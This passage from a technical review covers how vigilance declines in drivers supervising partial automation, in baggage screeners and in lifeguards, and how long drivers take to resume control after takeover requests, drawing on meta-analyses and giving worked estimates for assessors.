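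The same drivers did show signs of fatigue. Scanlon and colleagues recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) and measured how far the drivers' eyes were closed. EEG signs of fatigue and eye closure both increased over the hour and were higher under automation. Responses to hazards were somewhat faster under automation at first and then slowed to the manual level, but the difference between automated and manual driving was not significant in any ten-minute period. A tired driver can evidently still detect an easy hazard that stays in view for several seconds. An assessor should therefore not infer missed signals directly from physiological signs of fatigue.

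### Production cars on real roads

Researchers can't stage dozens of hazards in public traffic, so on-road studies usually give drivers a small extra task and measure how quickly they respond. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used this method in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (2024), with a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. People drove both manually and with partial automation, and the researchers timed their responses over eight consecutive periods. Responses slowed more over time under automation than in manual driving. They were slowest in the Volvo. The researchers attributed the differences between cars to the design of their interfaces.

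The usual extra task is the detection response task, in which a light, sound or vibration comes every three to five seconds and the driver responds to each one. Like the PVT, the reaction-time test from sleep research, it includes no events that the driver should ignore, so it can't show whether drivers would notice the car drifting out of its lane. Researchers mainly use it to measure workload and have generally taken slow responses to mean that the driver is busier. More recent work suggests that a driver with too little to do may also respond slowly. The steeper slowing under automation could therefore reflect either declining vigilance or growing effort.

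Other studies have not consistently found this trend. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on the road. In one on-road study, 30 drivers responded faster as the automated drive went on, the opposite of what Biondi and colleagues found. In another, with 71 drivers, EEG measures did not differ between automated and manual driving, although they did in Scanlon's simulator. Vasta and Biondi concluded that workload seems to vary over time but not in a consistent direction.

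Taken together, the studies showed no overall difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving. Supervising the automation may therefore be as demanding as Greenlee's drivers said, but no more demanding than driving manually.

The evidence on where drivers look is clearer. Drivers using partial automation looked at the road less, by about half a standard deviation. Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time when driving manually and 64 percent when using automation. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle, glances away from the road grew longer toward the end of automated drives, but not manual ones.

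Eddine and colleagues tested whether drivers who look away from the road take in what they see. Twenty-seven people drove a simulator for ten minutes with automation and ten minutes without, passing ten billboards in each drive, and then took a surprise memory test. They looked at more billboards under automation and recognised more of them afterwards. They were still paying attention, but some of it had shifted to the scenery.

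Drivers do not always disengage, however. In the on-road studies that Vasta and Biondi combined, drivers were not significantly more likely to use a phone or do other side tasks with automation. The large increase in simulators came from only three samples. Cooper and colleagues followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found no difference in hand-operated side tasks or visible signs of fatigue between driving with and without automation. In a year-long project by Dunn and colleagues, one group of 30 drivers did more side tasks under automation, but another group of 120 did not. An experimenter sat in the car in many of the on-road studies, which probably made some drivers behave more carefully than usual.

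The on-road studies in the meta-analysis measured workload, glances and side tasks. None of these measures shows what share of hazards or automation failures drivers catch, so there is no on-road detection curve to compare with Greenlee's.

### Baggage screeners

Airport screeners provide the best field evidence on detection, because their employers test them while they work. Software adds fake threats, such as knives, to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them.

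European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. An airport security expert told the researchers who later tested the limit that it was believed to be based on vigilance research. It did not come from research on X-ray screening. In *Why stop after 20 minutes*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners do a simulated 60-minute task, either without breaks or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not decrease in either group. Sterchi (2023) notes in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening* that the group without breaks reported slightly more distress.

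In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 41 screeners at a working airport for four months. Twenty-two could screen for up to an hour at a time, and the other 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Together they inspected 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions. About one image in 46 contained a projected threat, so a screener encountered one every six or seven minutes. Both groups detected about 86 percent of the threats.

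Within the longer sessions, the hit rate did not fall significantly when screeners had few or average numbers of images to inspect per minute. It fell when they had many, but only about 15 percent of images came at such a high rate. The estimated trend at average load was slightly downward, so a fall of a few percentage points is possible.

In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, screeners missed 6 percent of threats at first, 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30 while inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute. At slower inspection rates, the share of missed threats stayed level.

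Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort, as a theory by Rubinstein predicts, and that this reduces hits mainly when the work is heavy. Screeners who hurried would also report fewer doubtful images. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professionals had fewer hits and fewer false alarms after the first of four hours, which suggests that they became more cautious about reporting a threat. The airport data can't confirm this, because some of the bags that screeners sent for searching did contain prohibited items.

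The conditions at the airport probably helped the screeners. They worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, had up to 20 seconds for each image, and learned at once whether they had caught a projected threat. They could also stop when they felt tired, which would remove some of the worst performance from the later minutes. This bias is probably modest, since they ended only 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own. But the average session in this group lasted 35 minutes, so there is less evidence about the last part of the hour than the 60-minute limit suggests.

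Screeners surveyed after the study said, on average, that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues recommend considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, which fits the data better than a general rule of 20 or 60 minutes.

### Lifeguards, camera operators and air traffic controllers

A lifeguard may watch a pool for up to an hour without a break. In *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance*, Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2023) had ten experienced lifeguards, ten new lifeguards and ten people who had never done the job watch nine hour-long animations of a swimming pool. Each animation showed 16, 32 or 48 swimmers and contained 11 drownings at five-minute intervals. The victim sank quietly over 10, 30 or 90 seconds and resurfaced ten seconds later. Detection depended on the number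 of swimmers, the length of the drowning and the time on watch, and experienced lifeguards detected the most drownings.

Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, also found that detection fell at every level of experience, though experienced lifeguards maintained it for longer. As detection fell, people's eye movements became less regular, and how often and how long they looked at particular spots changed, though experienced lifeguards kept the length of their looks steady throughout.

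The 2023 experiment is weaker evidence about timing than about overall difficulty. All nine animations used the same places and times for the drownings. If a late drowning was in a place that was hard to see, performance would drop at that point in every animation, even if people were watching as well as before. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall cite this work as evidence of a decline within five minutes under complex conditions. The drownings were five minutes apart, so that claim depends on comparing one drowning with the next.

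These drownings stayed visible for much longer than Greenlee's hazards, yet people still missed them, probably because lifeguards had to divide their attention among many swimmers, any of whom might quietly start to sink. Mackworth's radar observers similarly had to watch for an echo that could appear in many places. Real drownings vary even more than the simulated ones. In footage of 24 drowning people cited by Sharpe and colleagues, half disappeared within about 90 seconds, some within about six.

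The available evidence suggests that the vigilance of camera operators and air traffic controllers may decline, but it does not show how the decline develops over time. Sharpe and Tyndall report that Donald and Donald found significant declines in threat detection among security camera operators, even though the operators were motivated and knew the task was critical. Sharpe and Tyndall do not give the length of the watch or the number of threats.

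They also point out that air traffic controllers now take mandatory breaks based on vigilance research. Like the European screening rule, this policy is poor evidence that controllers' detection declines, because regulators may simply have borrowed the laboratory result. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* tested professional controllers in laboratory and realistic tasks, but mainly to validate physiological measures of vigilance. The 15 percent fall in 30 minutes that it cites comes from an earlier study of a monotonous task.

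### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

Peter Hancock argues in *In search of vigilance* (2013) that the decline comes from experiments that force people to watch. Part of his argument is that laboratory displays are artificial. In 2014, Szalma and colleagues, including Hancock, found some support for this view. Detection stayed steady when they moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene.

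Greenlee and colleagues replied that their simulated drives also moved people through a three-dimensional scene, and detection fell anyway. Realistic movement, then, does not always prevent a decline. But their drives were otherwise much like laboratory tasks. The road was straight and almost empty, and vehicles appeared at a fixed pace. In the 60-driver study, participants also handed over their phones and watches and did not know how long the drive would last. The experiment therefore supports the claim that detection declines when people must keep watching a monotonous road, but ordinary driving offers more variety and more freedom to look away.

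Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance for 18 typical features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent non-signals and a long session. Tasks that were part of normal driving had an average of 36 percent of the features, while tasks that researchers had added to driving, such as responding to a light, had 64 percent. The three researchers concluded that the classic decline and published tests of driving vigilance have little in common.

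Much of this gap comes from incomplete descriptions. The publications did not specify 46 percent of the features for the driving tasks, compared with 13 percent for the added tasks. Another 18 percent of the features were clearly absent from the driving tasks, and 23 percent from the added tasks. Among the features that researchers described, the overlap was about 67 percent for driving tasks and 74 percent for added tasks. The review therefore does not show that driving differs greatly from a vigilance task. Researchers often left out information needed to compare the two, and gave a signal rate for only 21 percent of the driving tasks.

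The review also found that researchers asked drivers to hold a fixed speed or lane position in 74 percent of the simulator tasks but only 36 percent of the on-road ones. Other traffic was present in 48 percent of the simulator tasks and 91 percent of the on-road ones. Both differences make simulated driving more monotonous, which supports part of Hancock's argument.

The screeners provide a better test of his view, because they did real work and some could decide when to stop. Their steady detection at normal load suggests that the laboratory decline is not inevitable. However, performance also held up in the 2020 screening task, a simulation without that freedom, so realism and choice can't be the whole explanation. Screeners in both studies inspected still images, which may matter just as much, because a threat stays on the screen while the screener looks at another part of the bag.

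### How much to discount laboratory curves

The studies differ in how long signals lasted, who set the pace and how many places people had to watch:

| Study | Length of watch | Signals per hour | Time to detect each signal | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenlee's 60 drivers | 40 minutes | 48 or 96 | A third of a second | Fell by 7 to 21 percent |
| Scanlon and colleagues, simulated driving | 60 minutes | About 100 | 3.5 seconds | Accuracy about 99 percent overall |
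| Buser and colleagues, airport screening | Up to 60 minutes | About 9 | Up to 20 seconds | No clear fall except at high load |
| Sharpe and colleagues, animated pool | 60 minutes | 11 | 20 to 100 seconds, including time under water | Fell over time |

An assessor should not discount the laboratory curve when signals are brief and the operator cannot control the pace. Greenlee's results are consistent with a central estimate of a ten-point loss by 35 minutes and a pessimistic estimate of 20 points. Nor should an assessor discount the curve when the operator must watch many places at once, as a lifeguard does, even if each signal lasts many seconds.

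People who inspect still images at their own pace can show a much smaller decline than laboratory subjects. At normal load, a loss of no more than about three points in the first 40 minutes is a reasonable assumption. At high load, the seven-point loss that Meuter and Lacherez found after 30 minutes is a better estimate, and it is not much smaller than the laboratory figure. These figures apply only to operators who regularly encounter test signals and get feedback on their performance. People who watch reliable automation usually get neither test signals nor feedback.

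When a signal is easy to see and stays in one known place for several seconds, an assessor can disregard most of the expected fall in detection. The operator may still respond more slowly over time, so the assessor should subtract any added delay from the time budget.

The decline is hardest to judge in drivers supervising a partially automated car on a real road, because nobody has measured the share of hazards they detect over time. The simulator curve may be too steep for varied traffic, but it leaves out the effect of looking away. Suppose a driver notices 90 percent of very brief hazards while looking at the road and none while looking elsewhere. With Morando's figures, the driver would notice about 68 percent when driving by hand and 58 percent under automation. That ten-point difference is as large as the usual laboratory decline and would be present from the first minute.

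The real difference is probably smaller, because many hazards last longer than a glance and drivers can choose safer moments to look away. But if an assessor discounts the decline for a Level 2 driver without also lowering the starting level, the estimate will be too optimistic.

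## How long drivers take to resume control

A driver who hears a takeover request may have to put down a phone, find the problem on the road and choose a response before touching the controls. Researchers have measured takeover time in well over a hundred experiments, with averages ranging from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Much of that range comes from differences in how they defined takeover time and how long they gave drivers to respond.

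### Where the clock starts and stops

Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, or from the critical event if the car gives no request. In some experiments the automation switches off as soon as the request sounds. In others it keeps driving for a time, sometimes 30 seconds (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*). Drivers have much less reason to hurry in the second case, so the two kinds of result aren't comparable.

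Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, an end point that comes from a 2013 experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and a takeover request sounded five or seven seconds before they would have hit it. The researchers timed when drivers looked away from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and made their first deliberate input, defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of its travel. Smaller movements only steady the car or barely slow it. Many later studies use the same thresholds.

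Researchers often define takeover time as ending at "the start of manual driving". Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, trace this definition to ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) and note that people read the phrase in two ways. It can mean the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button, or the first deliberate steering or braking. The ISO document is a non-binding technical report, so it doesn't settle which reading to use. Liang and colleagues chose the second, which is also used here.

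Measured takeover time can differ by a second or more depending on which action counts as resuming control. Gold and Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers with a time budget of seven seconds first looked at the road after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8. In a 2013 experiment with the same time budget, drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.9 seconds. The gap between these actions can be much wider when nothing is urgent. In a study by Forster and colleagues, people reading a magazine looked up within about 1.4 seconds of the request but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

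*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up sooner, but their awareness did little to help predict takeover time. A quick glance at the road is therefore weak evidence that the driver will act quickly.

Drivers using partial automation often take over without any request, so there is no obvious point from which to measure takeover time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6 percent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is partly because braking often switches the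 system off. Takeover time measured from disengagement would be negative in most of these cases and would not show how long drivers took to respond to the hazard.

### The 2019 meta-analysis

The largest numerical summary is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies of partial or higher automation with 4,556 participants in total. The studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of people under each experimental condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

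The figure of 2.72 seconds is the average of the mean takeover times from each experimental condition. A condition with 20 participants counts as much as one with more than 100, and a situation that many laboratories simulated counts many times. The average therefore describes the experiments that researchers ran up to 2018, and it may differ considerably from the time a typical driver would take on a typical road.

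Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because the two conditions differ in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one mean from the other in each study and then averaged the differences:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
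| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | Four or five |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | Four or five |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s | Four or five |
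| Surrounding traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Four or five |

Holding a device delays drivers far more than looking at a fixed screen does. In a separate experiment, Zhang and other colleagues found that moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the takeover request. A phone in a dashboard mount should therefore delay the driver less than the same phone in the hand, although the driver's eyes are off the road in both cases.

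Many published averages may understate how long drivers take to respond to their first takeover request, because drivers get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so the results usually include second and later takeovers. Participants take about a second longer on the first trial, and a customer whose car has never issued a takeover request is in the same position.

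Comparing averages from different experiments can even reverse an effect. Within the same experiment, drivers took over faster when they received a takeover request. Across experiments, however, the mean was 2.75 seconds in conditions with a request and 2.40 seconds in conditions without one. The experiments with requests mostly simulated conditional automation, where drivers were more likely to be doing something else and had longer time budgets.

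### Why more time makes drivers slower

Takeover time depends strongly on urgency. Zhang and colleagues classified a situation as highly urgent if a collision was no more than eight seconds away or if participants had to react as quickly as possible. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in these situations, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one.

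Gold's drivers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Drivers given five seconds of warning braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven braked after 3.10. Both groups were doing the same task and faced the same crash, so the drivers with seven seconds could presumably have braked sooner.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Heikki Summala's research on ordinary braking, between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, which can be sensible. The longest mean in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds, matches an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which drivers saw a countdown that started at 60 seconds. At the other extreme, people in a study by de Winter and colleagues braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. Most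 of this difference is not due to how fast people can move.

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they were doing. Motivation might also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but cautious drivers may choose to take over promptly even when they don't have to.

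In urgent situations, the mean takeover time can make drivers look faster than they are. A driver who hits the obstacle without responding has no takeover time, so studies usually leave such drivers out of the average. If 18 of 20 drivers respond after an average of 2.5 seconds and the other two crash without touching the controls, the published mean would be 2.5 seconds. Shorter time budgets exclude more of the slow drivers, which lowers the mean further.

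### Slow drivers and missing conditions

Whether a human backup works depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grew with the mean, with a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions. So anything that slows the average driver by a second will usually slow the slowest drivers by more. Individual times also have a long tail on the slow side. Eriksson and Stanton, whose work Wang and Zhou cite, recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when the takeover was not urgent.

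Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a generally safe time budget, since a crash may result from a very rare delay, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. They could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because too many papers did not report them. These omissions are serious for a backup operator. Gold's participants had been driving for about 14 minutes when the takeover request came, whereas a real user may have had hours without incident. The few studies of drivers with closed eyes suggest a delay of more than a second.

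Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Drivers in a simulator know that they can't get hurt and may respond more slowly than they would on a road. In one comparison listed by Favaro and colleagues, drivers took 4.56 seconds to complete a takeover in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track. Simulator studies are probably more reliable for showing which of two conditions slows takeover than for measuring the difference in seconds.

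### What later reviews add

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, supports the finding about handheld devices. Tasks that occupied the eyes and the mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Zhang and colleagues had found no separate effect of hand movement once they accounted for holding a device. Most tasks that need hand movement also need the eyes, so the two effects were hard to separate in the older data.

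A more recent review from Athens, covering 51 studies, is harder to reconcile with the 2019 results. It reports that takeover requests are associated with a 65 percent reduction in takeover time, whereas the 0.58-second reduction that Zhang and colleagues found is closer to a fifth of a typical mean. It also links urgent requests to longer times and heavy traffic to shorter ones, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. These estimates come from a regression across studies, in which a difference between laboratories can easily look like an effect of traffic or urgency.

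Direct experiments support the older finding that drivers take longer to resume control in heavier traffic. Liang and colleagues reprint data from Körber and colleagues, in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Drivers on a crowded road have more to check before they can safely change lanes.

The same review suggests that the advantage of sound over a purely visual request varies a lot. Yoon and colleagues compared types of request while people talked on the phone or watched a video. Sound saved only about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.41 seconds in the meta-analysis. The advantage probably depends on whether people see the visual signal at all. In Favaro's simulator, half of the 40 drivers reported not noticing the warning icon on the central screen, although they had also received an audible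 warning.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to every situation. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than any update to the 2.72-second figure would.

### Test drivers on public roads

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report how long their drivers took to resume control after an alert. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports. Drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds in 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds in 487 at Mercedes-Benz. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi later examined records up to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, these records covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

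Liang and colleagues contrast these times with the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis and conclude that real cars and simulators can give very different results. But the drivers were also very different. Dixit and colleagues describe test drivers who had passed rigorous training, stayed constantly alert and took over whenever they felt uneasy. Their job was to watch the road, while many simulator participants were deliberately looking at something else.

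Test drivers had far more practice at taking over than any customer would. Mercedes-Benz reported 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one a mile. Google reported about one per 1,000 miles, which is still frequent for someone who drives all day. On city streets, the most common response time at the two companies was about 0.37 seconds, so many drivers probably had their hands on or very near the wheel.

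The records have other limitations. The rule counted time until the driver "assumed manual control", without the 2-degree or 10-percent threshold. Several companies reported only an upper limit, such as "less than one second". Timing started at the alert, so the records omit failures that the car did not detect.

Dixit and colleagues expected ordinary owners to be slower than test drivers, citing earlier research in which people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars than in test vehicles. They also found that test drivers' response times rose with miles driven and attributed this to growing trust, although they did not measure trust directly. Dinges and Durisek (2019) note in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* that only the early versions of California's annual report required these times, so later data can't settle the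 question.

### Picking a figure for a particular case

The employer's own records are the best source for how quickly a trained test driver responds to an alert, and about one second is a reasonable starting point. For a customer, an assessor can start from 2.15 seconds, the baseline of the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 520 mean takeover times. This baseline applies to conditional automation with an audible request, high urgency and no other traffic to consider, when the driver is doing a hands-free visual task.

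The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each change multiplies the baseline:

| Change from the baseline | Multiply by | Mean with this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld device | 1.26 | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 1.20 | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 1.28 | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 1.59 | 3.43 s |
| No sound in the request | 1.24 | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 0.84 | 1.80 s |
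| No visual task | 0.91 | 1.95 s |
| Partial automation | 0.75 | 1.62 s |

A handheld device adds 0.56 seconds to takeover time here, compared with 1.33 seconds in the within-study comparisons. The smaller figure is suitable for a central estimate and the larger one for a pessimistic estimate.

For a customer reading a handheld phone when the car urgently requests a takeover in traffic, the model gives a mean takeover time of 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. This is probably too low for a first takeover. If each participant did two takeovers and was a second faster the second time, the average would understate the first by half a second, and the corrected mean would be 3.75 seconds.

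The assessor then has to allow for slow drivers. In the 28 examples that Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation is between 26 and 61 percent of the mean. If it is 45 percent and the logarithms of individual times follow a bell curve, one driver in 20 would take more than 6.9 seconds and one in 100 more than 9.3. About 2 percent would not have started to steer or brake after eight seconds, the longest time budget that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly urgent. Drivers also need more time to avoid a collision after they start to steer or brake.

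This calculation leaves out drivers who never respond, so the assessor needs a separate estimate of how many there will be. It also gives little information about drivers who are drowsy or have been using the automation for hours. The multipliers for medium and low urgency predict when drivers will choose to act, not the shortest time they need.

The model predicts that a driver who is supervising partial automation and gets no alert will take about 1.8 seconds to make the first deliberate input after an urgent event, assuming no visual task and no other traffic to consider. That figure, too, covers only people who responded, so it doesn't show how often drivers would miss such an event altogether.

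## How much warning time a safe takeover needs

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, before most of the manoeuvre has happened. A driver who brakes two seconds after a takeover request may still hit the obstacle, swerve into another car or wander about the lane for half a minute. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, therefore divide a takeover into reaction, control and recovery. A time budget must cover the manoeuvre as well as the reaction.

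### Measures of takeover quality

A crash is the clearest sign of a bad takeover, but small experiments produce few crashes, and counting them doesn't distinguish a narrow escape from a safe takeover. Researchers therefore also measure how close the car came to crashing. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 40 metres from a wreck and approaching it at 20 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. The minimum time to collision is the lowest value during the takeover, so a low figure means a close call.

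Other measures describe how roughly the driver handled the car. Tyres can transmit only a limited force, and a car that brakes and swerves near that limit may skid. Lane deviation usually means the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how far the car strays to either side of its average path. Deliberate lane changes also raise this figure, so it is a fair measure only when drivers stay in their lane.

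These measures can conflict. Hard braking keeps the minimum time to collision long but endangers the car behind. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and found no agreed standard. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assessed 107 relevant papers and excluded 21 because they contained no objective measure of takeover quality.

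### Five seconds of warning against seven

The 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which a car ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash, also tested takeover quality. The researchers analysed 15 drivers who had five seconds of warning and 13 who had seven. Another 13 people drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash without an alarm.

Drivers given seven seconds of warning acted later than those given five, but had more time left after their first input, about 4.1 seconds against 2.9. They used roughly 0.8 of the two extra seconds to decide and 1.2 for the manoeuvre. More of them steered around the crash, and fewer braked. In the five-second group, two drivers swerved onto the hard shoulder, and some stopped completely although the middle lane was free.

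Gold and colleagues concluded that a shorter warning makes reactions faster but generally worse. Their acceleration data support this only weakly. The strongest combined braking and swerving averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds of warning and 5.7 m/s² with seven, but drivers varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The true average with five seconds could plausibly be about 4 m/s² higher than with seven, or nearly 2 m/s² lower.

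The contrast with manual driving is clearer. People who were driving manually averaged 2.9 m/s² when the crash appeared five seconds ahead and 1.8 when it appeared seven seconds ahead. Drivers who resumed control with seven seconds' warning were therefore about twice as rough as manual drivers with five. The manual groups had only five and eight drivers, and one of the group of five moved over before the crash was visible, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

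Only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes after a takeover request looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so not looking caused no collisions. On a busy road, some of these apparently successful takeovers could have ended in a crash.

A more recent experiment compared even shorter budgets. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, had 37 people supervise a hands-off partial automation system on a simulated motorway. The car ahead sometimes braked just as the system requested a takeover, leaving either three or five seconds until a collision:

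| | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver braked | 1.16 s | 1.28 s |
| Average deceleration | 3.2 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 0.36 m | 0.25 m |

A demanding memory task made no consistent difference to any of these measures. The car ahead braked almost three times as hard in the three-second condition, so the drivers' harder braking does not show that they overreacted. Their greater lane deviation is better evidence of poorer control. Goodridge and colleagues removed collisions from the analysis, so both columns leave out the worst takeovers.

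Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments from 48 articles. They found only weak evidence that less warning time impairs takeovers, but still recommended giving drivers more time. Non-driving tasks did impair takeovers, particularly those that make the same demands on the driver as driving does. Displaying extra information during the takeover did not help.

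Warning time may still matter despite the weak evidence, since many experiments compare two time budgets only two to four seconds apart, with few drivers in each group. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and, according to Goodridge and colleagues, found more crashes and harsher braking and swerving when the budget was short. Liang and colleagues report that Wan and Wu considered ten seconds acceptable and that safety improved little beyond that.

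### How long steering and gaze take to settle

Drivers need time to return to normal driving even when nothing dangerous happens. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied this in a moving simulator with experienced drivers on an 88-kilometre motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. It came back on after a minute of manual driving. The researchers compared steering, lane position and gaze in five-second steps through that minute.

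Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after taking over. Corrections and lane deviation then rose sharply and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the takeover. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation handed back control at regular six-minute intervals.

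Merat and colleagues report 46 participants and missing data from 12, which would leave 34, but they give results for 37. Their statistics imply that the lane-position analysis used only about 20 drivers, perhaps because many never looked away long enough to trigger a handover. They interpret the more frequent steering corrections after regular handovers as better control, although they note that such corrections normally indicate a more demanding task. The finding that steering takes tens of seconds to settle doesn't depend on that interpretation.

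Other data suggest a faster recovery. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a simulator study of stabilisation, steering variability stopped changing significantly about eight seconds after a takeover. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. The comparison ended there, so it could not have shown a slow improvement like the one in Merat's experiment. Even eight seconds is longer than the six-second average warning in the experiments the study reviewed, so in a typical experiment the car would reach the hazard before the driver's steering had settled.

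This evidence doesn't justify a 40-second time budget, because drivers can avoid a crash before their driving is perfectly steady again. But drivers may handle a second hazard badly if it comes within the first half minute. A system that hands over control just before a complicated junction exposes them to this risk even if they respond promptly.

### Takeovers without urgency

A car about to leave the motorway can request a takeover well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton studied such requests in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 miles an hour in moderate traffic and either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* (2017) reports that requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

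Drivers who were only monitoring the automation took a median of 4.56 seconds to take back control, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds, as Digital Trends reported. Drivers who were reading took significantly longer. Eriksson and Stanton warned against using takeover times from emergencies to decide how much warning drivers should get before a routine handover.

The slowest driver was supposed to be watching the road and had no reason to hurry, so that time does not show that anyone needed 25 seconds. But the delay alone doesn't reveal whether a driver is unhurried or unable to respond. If the car's automation switched itself off after ten seconds, no one would be in control in either case. The requests were also so frequent that practice probably made the participants faster than first-time users.

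### Estimating how many drivers respond too late

Suppose that takeover times average three seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The two parameters of this log-normal distribution are

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) ≈ 0.223

μ = ln(3) − σ² / 2 ≈ 0.987,

and the share of drivers who have not acted by the end of a time budget *B* is

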